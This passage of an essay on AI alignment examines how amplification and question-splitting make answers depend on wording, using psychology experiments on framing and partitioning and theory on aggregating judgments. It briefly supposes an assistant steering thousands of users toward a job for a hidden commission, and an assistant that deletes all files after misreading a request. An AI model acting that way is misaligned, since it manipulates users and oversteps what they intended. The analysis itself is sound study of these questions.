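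Abram Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) extends the idea from steps that people endorse to steps that they *should* endorse. Legitimate reasoning, for example, has valid logic, credible assumptions and no conclusion chosen in advance. Demski warns against building a system to maximize people's endorsement, because it would probably exploit flaws in how they decide what to endorse. Demski instead proposes that people and AI systems improve their shared sense of legitimacy, and hopes that a roughly correct start would be enough, as in Christiano's argument.

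A reader objected that people's ideas about legitimate reasoning conflict, and that people who resolve the conflicts differently can reach different end states and would then reject each other's. The reader still thought people should make choices that seem legitimate at the time, knowing that a slightly different start would have led them to a different end state.

Anyone who accepts this has to say who must find the answers acceptable. People who have reached the end state are poor judges, for the reason Carlsmith gave about brainwashing. Today's user would reject brainwashing, but would also reject some changes of mind that they would have been right to make. A workable compromise is to inform today's user accurately and ask them about one modest change at a time, though by the tenth change the earlier ones will have somewhat altered the user who is judging.

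### Asking about "daily life"

This view handles cases like the job offers well. An assistant can report that the verdict depends on whether "daily life" counts as one consideration or two, then ask the user which seems right. It could also report the 43 percent threshold for pay, which is the same however the considerations are grouped. Procedures that return different verdicts can therefore produce the same report of what the verdict depends on.

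AI companies already want their assistants to do something similar. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company intends its models to behave, gives the example of an assistant that misunderstands "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. OpenAI wants its models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user intends, and to ask when appropriate. Anthropic has not committed to a unique target either. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that by good values they mean genuine care combined with the practical wisdom to apply it, rather than "a fixed set of 'correct' values".

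However, an assistant can report only the dependence it has looked for. The number of ways to group considerations grows quickly, from five for three considerations to 115,975 for ten. The assistant has to choose a few groupings to try and even fewer to mention, and the user will probably never think about the rest.

### Who chooses within the range

Whoever picks the procedure can pick the answer, much as the person who sets a committee's agenda can sometimes steer its decision even though every member votes freely. For example, suppose a recruitment website earns a commission from the company offering job A. It has 10,000 users who would do well in either job, and an impartial method would send half of them to each. The website adopts the two-part split, and all 10,000 choose A. Each answer is acceptable, so checking answers one at a time can't reveal that the website moved 5,000 people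 to job A for its own profit.

The natural reply is to add a condition on how people choose the procedure. The condition could require the website to commit to a procedure before it knows who is paying, or to pick one at random from *R*. A random choice would make the commission irrelevant but leave people's careers partly to chance, though only among jobs that suit them. A corrigible assistant would also have to tell its users about the commission, since corrigibility includes keeping them informed.

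Letting the user choose seems better still, but whoever writes the question can influence the answer. "Should commute and hours count as one thing?" and "Should pay count for half?" both put the same choice to the user, who might say no to the first and yes to the second. Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that this difficulty is fundamental, because people's goals are partly unsettled and easy to influence. He knows of no principled line between giving someone good counsel and manipulating them.

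Byrnes goes through several attempts to draw one:

- Developers could penalize an AI system for changing what the user wants, compared with what they would have wanted if the system had done nothing. But true information also changes what people want.
- They could count influence as good if it moves the user towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection. Byrnes takes this more seriously but doesn't know how to train a system to do it. It would also bring back the single target that this view was supposed to make unnecessary.
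- They could build a system that informs the user without trying to affect what the user ends up wanting. Byrnes thinks such a system would be bad at explaining anything difficult, because a good explainer has to aim at being understood, and people's beliefs affect their desires.

He is concerned with future AI that works like a brain, and he declines to say how the argument applies to language models. He notes that many people would simply train a language model on human judgments about which conversations are good and which are manipulative. That training may stop an assistant from hiding a commission, but it is less likely to catch an honest assistant whose phrasing of a question shifts everyone's judgment slightly in the same direction.

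### Having to act in one way

The other objection is that a system can't act on a set of answers. Nobody can take both jobs, and an assistant that accepts job A and then rents a flat near job B has combined two acceptable answers into a bad plan.

Countries face the same problem with traffic. Driving on the left and driving on the right both work well, but everyone in a country has to use the same side. The solution is to pick one option and keep to it, and to judge whole courses of action instead of separate steps. The system's behavior is then unique by convention, and nobody has to claim that the other option was wrong.

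When someone asks for code without saying more, a model could explain the code in detail or just deliver code that runs. OpenAI writes that a model might in theory derive the right choice from broader principles, but that this would be impractical and make its behavior harder to predict. So the company sets defaults for many such choices, which users and developers can override.

A default does little good if people discover they dislike it only after it is too late to change. Christiano's argument has the same limit, because correcting a mistake requires another chance to choose. If a city demolishes a neighborhood to build the first transit system, later feedback can't restore the homes of residents who would have preferred the second. Before a step like that, an assistant should ask, or choose an option that keeps the others open.

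### When the user can't answer

Asking works when the user understands the question, has a view or can form one, and is there to reply. During long tasks that an assistant carries out alone, the user often isn't there. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI expects a model in this situation to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling side effects. If a task involves 1,000 choices and only ten are hard to reverse, the assistant could ask about those ten, but the other 990 can together limit the user's options. An assistant that arranges interviews, references and flat viewings might make each choice sensibly and still leave the user, a month later, with only one practical option. A reader of Dai's post raised the same problem for whole societies, asking whether a series of steps that each seem good to the people of the time could lead to several different stable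 outcomes, including some that we would rightly consider terrible.

Byrnes describes a more severe version of the problem of needing too many human judgments in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026). A person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, so people would have to make billions or trillions of judgments to approve every plan that useful AI systems consider. Developers would need to train a substitute to predict what the user would say. When the user is away, the substitute's guess determines how "daily life" is divided, and that guess is one more part of the procedure that could have been different.

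Some questions are too hard for the user to understand, even with plenty of time. Byrnes imagines an AI system inventing new nanotechnology whose next step would be to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase that means nothing to its supervisor. A reader suggested that the system could explain the idea through simpler ones until the supervisor could follow. But this is amplification again, so someone has to decide how to break up the explanation. The supervisor's approval could depend on that decision, just as the original answer depended on how the question was broken up.

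It sometimes helps to separate what the user can't judge from what only the user can decide. A company owner may be unable to assess a plan for securing the company's network, but can say whether a day without service would be worse than a leak of customer records. The answer rules out some plans, and whether the remaining ones would stop an attack is a question of fact. This approach works only if someone notices the trade-off and describes it fairly to an owner who can't check the description.

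## How wording and splitting change people's judgments

Ought never compared two ways of splitting or wording the same claim, but psychologists have run experiments of this kind since the 1970s. They give different groups different versions of the same question and compare the groups' average answers. Random differences between people should largely average out in large groups, but if the version itself shifts answers in some direction, the averages will differ however large the groups are.

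The usual design also resembles HCH, because each participant sees one version of the question and doesn't know that another exists, like a copy of Hugh who receives a subquestion.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. Of 152 students, 72 percent preferred a program under which "200 people will be saved" to one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another 155 students got the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under the first program, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent preferred the first program.

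Chance alone would typically make two groups of this size differ by about 5 percentage points, but these differed by 50. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently if given the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They explained that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and tend to avoid risk when considering gains and accept it when considering losses. The word "saved" leads people to see the outcomes as gains, while "die" leads them to see losses.

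In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the same reversal at roughly half the original size. David Mandel objected that the two wordings don't mean quite the same thing, because people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". In Mandel's experiments the framing effect disappeared when the text said "exactly 200". Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson then ran the problem with "exactly" and still found the effect.

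People here violate what Kahneman and Tversky (1984) call the invariance criterion of rational choice, which is the same as invariance to rewording. Someone could reasonably choose either program, but it is much harder to defend a procedure that chooses one when the question mentions survivors and the other when it mentions deaths.

### One decision judged as two

Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is closer to decomposition, because it splits a decision into parts. They asked 150 people to make two choices:

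- a sure gain of $240, or a 25 percent chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75 percent chance to lose $1,000

In the first choice, 84 percent of people took the sure gain, and 87 percent took the gamble in the second. The 73 percent who did both ended up with a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3 percent chose, gives a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When the researchers showed 86 other people the two pairs already combined, all of them chose the better one.

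Different values can't explain this pattern, since everyone prefers the extra $10. The pattern also persisted with real payoffs. The participants saw both choices together and were told to look at both before answering, an advantage that assistants in a tree would lack. In amplification, the two choices could go to different assistants, who would reply "take the sure gain" and "take the gamble". Neither reply would look wrong to the person combining them, who would discover the mistake only by going back to the dollar amounts and adding them up.

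Splitting a gamble into stages also changes which option people choose. One group of 85 people had a 75 percent chance of winning nothing and a 25 percent chance of reaching a second stage, where they could have either $30 for sure or an 80 percent chance of $45. They had to choose before the game began, and 74 percent chose the $30. Another group of 81 people got the same gamble with the stages combined, so they chose between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $45. Only 42 percent chose the $30.

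The people given the staged version apparently answered as if they had already reached the second stage, where the $30 looked certain. "Suppose we get that far. What should we do then?" is a natural subquestion. Asking it shouldn't change the choice of someone who follows the usual rules of expected utility, but many people don't follow those rules, so their preference depends on whether they are asked the subquestion.

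### Support theory and the effect of naming parts

Framing can affect judgments of fact as well. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge the probability of a description of an event and not of the event itself. They wrote the judged probability that hypothesis A is true rather than hypothesis B as

*P*(A, B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)),

where *s* is support, the strength of the evidence a person can find for a hypothesis as it is described. Two descriptions of the same event can have different amounts of support.

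Suppose someone finds equal support for a new tram line opening late and opening on time, say 2 for each. They will judge the probability of a late opening to be 2/4, or 50 percent. If "late" is then reworded as "late because of planning objections, a contractor's failure or any other cause", the longer description brings more reasons to mind, so its support rises to 3 and the probability to 3/5, or 60 percent. Spelling out the ways to finish on time instead would lower the probability of a late opening to 2/5, or 40 percent. Tversky and Koehler confirmed both effects in experiments. They also found that people's probability judgments for two opposite hypotheses add up to about 100 percent, but those for three or more alternatives add up to more.

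In 1997 Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky revised the theory to distinguish two steps. If A consists of two parts that can't both happen, A₁ and A₂, then

*s*(A) ≤ *s*(A₁ or A₂) ≤ *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂).

The first inequality concerns naming the parts within a single question, and the second concerns judging them separately and adding up the results. Amplification does the second whenever it sends the parts to different assistants, and some evidence suggests that this matters more than naming the parts. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes an experiment in which people judged which business school would next top a magazine's ranking. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford in the question did not raise the probability people gave to a school other than Wharton winning, but asking for a separate probability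 for each school did raise the total.

Naming parts can also lower the judged probability of the whole when the parts are atypical, as Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" to be less likely than death from disease, even though the two are the same. The atypical examples seem to draw attention away from heart disease and cancer, which people would otherwise have thought of. Naming typical examples made little difference.

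Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two events alone, although it can never be less likely than either. People would make this error if they averaged the two likelihoods, because pairing a likely event with an unlikely one gives an average below the likely event's own likelihood.

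The size and even the direction of the shift depend on which parts the question names, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a few points whenever a question lists its parts.

### Missing branches and double branches

Engineers use fault trees to list the ways a system can fail, grouped into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a tree of reasons a car might fail to start, such as a weak battery or a defective fuel system, with a last branch for "all other problems". They asked people to imagine 100 such cases and divide them among the branches. Other groups got a tree with several large branches removed.

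The removed causes still stop cars from starting, so all of their cases belong under "all other problems". If one group gives 40 of the 100 cases to three branches, a group that doesn't see those branches should give about 40 more to "all other problems". That branch gained much less, and the remaining cases went to the causes still listed. Experienced mechanics made this error too. People also judged a branch more important when it was presented as two, though adding detail to the whole tree had little effect.

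Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three of the explanations psychologists have proposed for the missing cases: that people don't think of the missing causes, that they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and that they trust the tree to list what matters. Trusting the tree would be sensible if an expert had drawn it, but it would mislead people if the tree left out an important cause.

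Dividing an attribute has a similar effect on values. The invented job-offer example didn't show whether people would notice that a longer list counts some things twice. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) tested nearly that case in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*. They had business students judge hypothetical jobs on three objectives (security, income and career opportunities) and assign a weight to each objective. Eight groups got different versions that divided some of the objectives into two more specific attributes.

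One group of students gave job security a weight of 0.30. Another group saw it split into "stability of the firm" and "personal job security", and gave these 0.20 and 0.24, or 0.44 together. The students set their own weights, so the second group could have kept the total at 0.30, but on average they did not. Most students also weighted the attributes unequally. When there were at least four attributes, about 80 percent gave the most important one more than three times the weight of the least important.

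A difference of this size can easily change which option scores higher. Suppose job A scores 5 points more than job B on security and 3 points less on every other attribute. With a weight of 0.30 on security, A trails by 0.6 points (1.5 − 2.1). With a weight of 0.44, A leads by about 0.5 points (2.2 − 1.68).

Weber and colleagues found the same bias with several ways of eliciting weights. It was somewhat weaker when they derived the weights from people's judgments of whole jobs. This counts slightly against decomposition, because amplification is meant to work without whole judgments.

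### The pull towards equal shares

Many of these results fit a simple account in which people dividing something among categories start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, call the starting point an "ignorance prior". With four categories, it is 25 percent each, whatever the categories are.

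Wording alone can determine how many categories people consider. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb report that students at the University of Chicago gave a median probability of 30 percent that "the temperature on Sunday will be higher than any other day next week". When the question was whether "the highest temperature of the week will occur on Sunday", the median was 15 percent. The first version suggests two possibilities (Sunday is the hottest day or it isn't), and the second suggests seven.

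Fox and Clemen also varied the categories directly. They asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose work includes eliciting probabilities from others, how large the society would be in five years. One group had one category above 1,000 members and four below, and the other had four above and one below. In another experiment, MBA students trained in probability estimated the year-end values of two stock indexes. For one index, "4,000 or below" was one of four categories, and for the other that range was split into three of the four.

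We can estimate how strong the pull is by treating a judgment as a mixture. Let *b* be what the person would say without the pull, *k* the weight on equal shares, and *m* the number of categories, out of *n*, that make up the event. Then

judged probability = (1 − *k*)*b* + *k*(*m*/*n*).

The two groups' medians give two equations, which we can solve for *k*:

| Question | Judges | Event as one category | Event as several categories | Weight on equal shares (*k*) |
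|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta index at 4,000 or below | MBA students | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| NASDAQ at 4,000 or below | MBA students | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Society above 1,000 members | Decision analysts | 12% | 27% | 25% |

The median student rated their knowledge of the Jakarta index at 0 out of 10, and their answers reflected only the categories. The same students rated their knowledge of the NASDAQ at 7, and the categories influenced those answers half as much. The analysts judged a different question, so their lower figure doesn't cleanly measure the benefit of expertise, but they still more than doubled their probability for the event when it was split into more categories.

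The mixture is only a rough description. In another experiment, participants divided financial aid among students from families in different income brackets. Families with incomes up to $75,000 received 96 percent of the aid when five of the six brackets covered their incomes and 48 percent when only one did. Applied to these results, the formula would imply an underlying preference for giving these families 129 percent of the aid, which is impossible.

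Grouping the categories first, an apparent fix for double counting, shifts people's tendency to split evenly to the level of the groups. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe a study in which MBA students divided retirement savings between two vendors, then among each vendor's funds, which covered stocks, bonds and real estate. Real estate received a median of 38 percent when it was a vendor's only fund, 20 percent when it shared a vendor with bonds, and 24 percent when it shared one with stocks.

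Some cases are hard to call errors. In one, people acted as executors and divided an estate among six grandchildren, two of them the children of one son and four the children of the other. When people first had to say how much each son's children should receive, 25 percent gave the two families equal amounts, compared with 8.5 percent when they allocated money directly to the grandchildren. Equal shares for families and equal shares for grandchildren are both familiar ideas of fairness, and asking about the families first made equal shares for families easier to think of.

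People may also treat the way options are split as information. In *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein had 299 people choose one item from each of four menus. Each menu listed three options separately and grouped three others on one line. When the animal charities had separate lines, 85 percent chose one of them, compared with 53 percent when they shared a line. Across the four menus, listing an option separately raised its chance of being chosen by 36 percentage points.

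A tendency to give each option an equal share can't explain this, because people can't divide a single choice. Further experiments suggested that people took the menu as a sign of what others usually choose, which is reasonable if the person who wrote the menu knew what others choose. An assistant in a tree might similarly assume that the person who gave job security two lines had a reason, when that person had only written down the first list that came to mind.

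### When splitting makes an estimate more accurate

Splitting a question can also improve estimates, which helps explain why it was popular among forecasters. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly assigned 151 people to answer questions either directly or in parts. The people who worked in parts made better estimates, especially on problems they knew little about.

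Later work showed that whether splitting helps depends on the problem. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed two earlier studies of estimates that people made by multiplying several components. Splitting improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain values, but not on six problems without them. They then ran their own experiments, in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Splitting again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but it often made estimates worse on the other problems.

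Suppose you estimate how many liters of milk a country drinks in a year by multiplying five components, such as the population and the share of people who drink milk. If each component is wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, some of the errors cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. This is a big improvement if your direct guess could be wrong by a factor of 100. But if you work for a dairy and your direct guess would be within a factor of two, splitting the question will probably make your estimate worse.

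The errors must also be independent to cancel. If all five components are too high by a factor of two, the product is too high by a factor of 32. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that estimates made by multiplying are especially sensitive to correlated errors. Copies of one person are especially likely to make correlated errors.

These studies support the one-target view in the case that suits it best, where the quantities have true values and splitting can bring people's estimates closer to them. Their results are consistent with those of the category studies because the tasks differ. Someone who divides 100 percent among categories can always fall back on equal shares, but that fallback doesn't exist for someone estimating a country's population and its daily milk consumption.

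However, two splits can each give a more accurate estimate than a direct guess and still give very different estimates. Say the true value is one million and people's direct guesses are around 10,000. If one split gives 400,000 and another gives three million, both are proportionally much closer to the true value than the guesses, but they differ by a factor of more than seven. Armstrong and MacGregor compared splitting with not splitting, so their results don't show how often two good splits give similar estimates.

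### More judges, firmer contradictions

The experiments on wording and categories settle one part of the dispute by showing a source of disagreement that more judges would not remove. Their results are averages, medians or percentages over groups of people, which removes most of the random variation, but the answers still shift with the wording or categories. The wide spread among Ought's judges may still have been mostly noise.

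They could even make it worse. Suppose a developer settles the disease problem by majority vote, and judges choose as Tversky and Kahneman's students did. With one judge for each wording, there is a 56 percent chance that the "saved" judge picks the sure option and the "die" judge picks the gamble. The chance of these opposite verdicts rises to about 80 percent with a panel of five for each wording, and to about 99 percent with panels of 25. Irving's remedy of asking different questions might at least expose a systematic error like this.

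The students' answers of 25 and 75 percent for the Jakarta index can't both be good estimates, so at least one of them is an error, as the one-target view holds. Those answers can be compared with the index's published value, but no such result will show whether 0.30 or 0.44 was the correct weight for job security.

### What experience, warnings and a second split can do

Knowledge reduces the pull towards equal shares more than anything else in these experiments. Besides the comparison of the two stock indexes, Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe a study in which people watched shapes flash on a screen and then estimated how often each kind had appeared. When the shapes appeared more slowly and more often, the pull weakened but did not vanish. In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found weaker effects among people with more relevant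 experience and among those with stronger or more accessible preferences.

The effect doesn't always appear. Researchers let 300 children and adults choose candy from several bowls and found no sign that the arrangement affected adults' choices, even when they closely followed an earlier experiment that had found an effect. Adults who divided 12 food tokens among zoo animals weren't affected either. In tasks this easy, perhaps people can see all the options at once and take what they want.

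Amplification's questions are much harder, and its judges work under tight limits. When researchers made people remember a long string of numbers while requesting a share of a common pool, people asked for amounts closer to an equal share. Ought's 90-second limit probably put a similar strain on its participants, though nobody measured this.

Warning people that the categories are arbitrary has done surprisingly little to reduce these effects. In the financial-aid experiment, which produced the gap between 96 and 48 percent, the researchers told participants that the income brackets "were chosen arbitrarily" and that they should feel free to give any bracket 0 or 100 percent. The MBA students had used the last digit of their own phone numbers to decide which index went with which categories, so they had good reason to know that the categories carried no information.

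The effects of a split can stay strong even when people see a second one, which could show them that the first was only one option. According to Williams et al. (2020), a team led by Xing found this with the income brackets, using a procedure that stressed that the brackets were arbitrary and in some cases showed participants both sets. Comparison can help, since everyone chose correctly when Tversky and Kahneman added up the two pairs of gambles, but there the researchers did the addition and one option was plainly better. People who see two sets of brackets still have to work out for themselves what a consistent answer would be.

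The form of the answer matters a little. Tversky and Koehler found that the sum of people's estimates for the parts exceeds their estimate for the whole by less when they estimate frequencies ("how many cases in 100?") instead of probabilities. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that the categories influence people's answers even when they can give a range instead of a single number, although someone who knows nothing about the Jakarta index could answer "between 0 and 100 percent".

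If people can't avoid the shift, a developer could try to subtract it afterwards. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model much like the mixture above. Under that mixture, the answer to any question with two possible outcomes includes the same pull, *k*/2. If *k* is one half, someone who believes an index has a 60 percent chance of finishing below 4,000 and a 40 percent chance of finishing below 2,000 will answer 55 and 45 percent. Subtracting one answer from the other cancels the pull and leaves 10 points, half of the 20-point difference in their beliefs. If we do this for every range and scale up the differences until they total 100 percent, we recover the person's beliefs. For the median student asked about Jakarta, every difference would be zero, so scaling could not recover their beliefs.

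*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes a similar correction for the weights people give to attributes. It assumes that people start from equal weights at each branching of the tree and adjust too little towards their "innate preferences", which the correction then estimates from the weights they give. This is reasonable for someone who already knows roughly how much job security matters to them, but the bias was weakest among people with strong preferences. The people who most need the correction may have had no settled weight before they saw the list, in which case the estimate would not describe a preference they already had.

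## How the same step judgments can add up to different answers

Suppose a developer found judges with none of the biases in these experiments. The number of lines a list gives to job security doesn't affect their judgments, and the probability they give for each step of an argument is exactly what the evidence supports. Someone still has to combine their judgments, and two sensible ways of doing so can produce opposite verdicts from the same judgments. So even finding such judges wouldn't vindicate the one-target view, which blames disagreement on mistakes.

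### Four steps at 80 percent

Suppose the case for a tram line depends on forecasts of construction cost, running costs, passenger numbers and fares, and fails if any one of them is wrong. Four unconnected consultants made the forecasts, and each forecast has an 80 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The developer uses a weakest-link rule, as Ought did for its film reviews, with a threshold of 50 percent. All four forecasts pass, so the verdict is to build.

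Now suppose one judge gets all four forecasts as a single step and must estimate the probability that all four are right. The correct answer is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. That is below the threshold, so the verdict is not to build, even though the forecasts, the evidence and the rule are the same as before.

The gap widens as arguments get longer. If an argument has twenty independent steps, each 80 percent likely to be true, every step would pass, but the chance that all of them hold is about 1 percent. So when judges are accurate, splitting an argument into finer steps makes a weak argument more likely to be accepted. In Ought's study, however, finer splitting gave sceptics more chances to defeat a claim.

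Some philosophers think an argument should be measured by its weakest link. John Pollock, for example, endorsed this as a measure of how strongly an argument justifies its conclusion. Justification may well differ from probability, but if a city built every tram line whose case passed this test, about three in five of those cases would contain at least one bad forecast.

### Multiplying instead of passing or failing

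The obvious fix is to pass the probabilities up the tree and multiply them, so that the split no longer affects the result. Four steps at 0.8 each, two pairs at 0.64 each, and a single merged step at 0.41 all give about 0.41. The developer then needs only one threshold, at the top of the tree.

Multiplying works because the forecasts are independent. Suppose one consultant made all four with the same computer model, so that they are either all right or all wrong. Each forecast still has an 80 percent chance of being right, but the chance that all four are right is now also 80 percent. Judges who see one forecast each will still say 80 percent, and the product will still be 41 percent. Judges who see two each will notice that the two are either both right or both wrong and say 80 percent for the pair, which gives a product of 64 percent. A judge who sees all four will say 80 percent. The verdict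 again depends on the split, and this time the weakest-link rule happens to give the right probability.

If four steps each have an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold can be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. It is 20 percent when no two steps ever fail together, because the four 20 percent chances of failure then add up to an 80 percent chance that at least one step fails.

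Probability theory has an exact formula that covers all these cases. For steps A, B, C and D,

*P*(A, B, C and D) = *P*(A) × *P*(B given A) × *P*(C given A and B) × *P*(D given A, B and C).

To use it, the developer would ask each judge to assume that the earlier steps hold. With a single consultant, the first judge would say 80 percent and the others 100 percent, and the product would be right. But the judge of the twentieth step would have to understand the other nineteen, which is hard within a few hundred characters. Ought's judges assumed the subclaims were true when they judged a root claim, but those who judged a subclaim assumed nothing about the others.

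The formula also requires every judge to use the same evidence. If the developer multiplies figures from judges who read different quotations, the result isn't the probability of the conclusion given everything they read, even if each figure is correct given what that judge read.

Small errors in step judgments compound when the judgments are multiplied. If the judges of the four independent forecasts each said 85 percent instead of 80, the product would be 52 percent and the city would build. A cautious judge who never rates a step above 95 percent would give a flawless 50-step proof a score of at most about 8 percent.

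Even an exact product is only the probability that this particular argument holds. The tram line might pay for itself another way, such as by attracting new businesses. If there is a 30 percent chance of that when a forecast is wrong, the total probability that the line pays for itself is 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.3, or about 59 percent, and the city should build after all. A tree with no branch for such alternatives omits this added probability.

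Developers also have to choose how to combine step judgments when they train a model to score each step of a mathematical solution and use those scores to pick the best of several solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) defines a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, and calculates it by multiplying the step scores. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compares the product, minimum, maximum and mean of step scores, and reports that the choice significantly affects performance. The mean did slightly better than the minimum, but the researchers kept the minimum as their default because one error invalidates a proof.

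These rules can rank the same two solutions differently. A solution whose steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 beats one with four steps at 0.7 on the product (0.36 to 0.24) and the mean (0.8 to 0.7), but loses on the minimum (0.5 to 0.7).

The right rule also depends on what the scores mean. Some models estimate the chance of reaching the correct answer from a given step, so each score already accounts for the later steps. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) explains that multiplying such scores makes no sense because they depend on one another. If a solution has a 50 percent chance of success at each of four steps, the product is 6 percent, even though the chance after the last step is still 50 percent. Using only the last score worked much better for these models, while the product and minimum worked better for models trained on human labels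 or another model's judgments. Practice still varies, even within one comparison in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which uses the product for some models and the minimum for others. At least in mathematics, developers can test each rule on problems with known answers.

### Three judges and a contract

Combining the votes of several people raises a different problem, which doesn't involve probabilities at all. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. A court has to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it, and not otherwise. The three judges think as follows:

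| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant wins by two votes to one if the court votes on liability, but loses if it votes on the two premises and applies the law to the results. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Every judge applied the law correctly and holds consistent opinions, so a defender of the one-target view can't blame the conflict on anyone's reasoning. Two of the judges must be wrong about the facts or the law, but correcting them would change the step judgments rather than improve how they are combined.

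Majority voting isn't the only rule with this problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule for combining the opinions of two or more people can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible mix of opinions, as long as each person's own opinions are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.
- It gives everyone's opinions equal weight.
- It treats all claims alike. The verdict on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and two claims with the same supporters get the same verdict.
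- The group's verdicts are complete (it accepts each claim or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both), and include everything that follows from them.

The theorem applies whenever the group has to judge two separate claims, whether both are true, and whether it is false that both are true. In the three-judge case, exactly two judges support each of the claims "there was a valid contract", "there was a breach" and "it is false that there were both". A rule that treats all judges alike and all claims alike must therefore accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept that there were both a contract and a breach, which implies two of the rejected claims. The same argument works for a larger odd number of judges if the extra judges are added in pairs, one who accepts both premises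 and one who rejects both, because support for the three claims stays equal. With an even number, half the judges can accept "both" and half its negation, and no such rule can choose between them.

The theorem shows that a developer who wants to rule out such conflicts has to give up one of the conditions, but it doesn't show that the conflicts are common.

### Letting the premises decide

The court can stop treating all claims alike, vote only on the premises, and derive the verdict on liability from them. The result is always consistent if the premises are logically independent, meaning that any combination of yes and no is possible. Amplification does something similar whenever several people vote on each subquestion and the remaining answers in the tree are derived from those votes.

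This rule can produce an answer that every member of the group rejects. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and have to decide whether to give up a pay rise so that the company can buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition still has a majority of two to one in its favour, so the rule commits them to making it.

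It is also unclear which claims should count as premises. A worker might find it easier to judge whether the sacrifice is worthwhile than how serious the danger is, and could reason backwards from the first to the second. List and Pettit point out that one person's conclusion may be another's premise, and that nothing about the claims themselves determines which is which. In amplification, whoever splits the question picks the premises, and so has the same power over the result as someone who sets a committee's agenda. Deriving the conclusion from the premises therefore gives one consistent answer for a given split, but different splits can still give different answers.

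A group can also accept a claim only when it has very broad support. If the group has to judge *k* claims (counting each claim and its negation as one), its verdicts will never contradict each other if it requires a majority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k*. But this rule leaves many questions undecided. With three claims, the court would need a majority of more than two thirds, and since every vote in the contract case is two to one, it would decide nothing. For a tree with 1,000 connected claims, the group would need more than 99.9 percent.

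Majority voting is safe if the judges can be arranged from left to right so that, on every claim, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. With an odd number of judges, the majority then agrees with the middle judge on everything, so its verdicts are as consistent as that judge's own opinions. The contract judges can't be arranged like this. Judge 3 would have to stand between the other two to keep the supporters of each premise together, but Judge 3 is also the only one who says yes on liability, so the noes would be on both sides. List and Pettit mention that discussion might bring people's opinions into such an order, but judges who each see only one step have little opportunity for it.

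### When earlier verdicts bind later ones

A group can also stay consistent by sticking to what it has already decided. List (2004), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, analyses groups that do this while considering claims one at a time. If the claims a group has already accepted imply an answer to the next one, it adopts that answer. Otherwise, it follows its initial disposition, the verdict it would give if it considered that claim alone.

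The working paper behind the article (List, 2002) describes a government with three members. Each member wants to spend more on two of three areas (education, health care and defence), and no two members want the same pair. All the members oppose a tax rise, but they agree that spending more on all three areas would require one.

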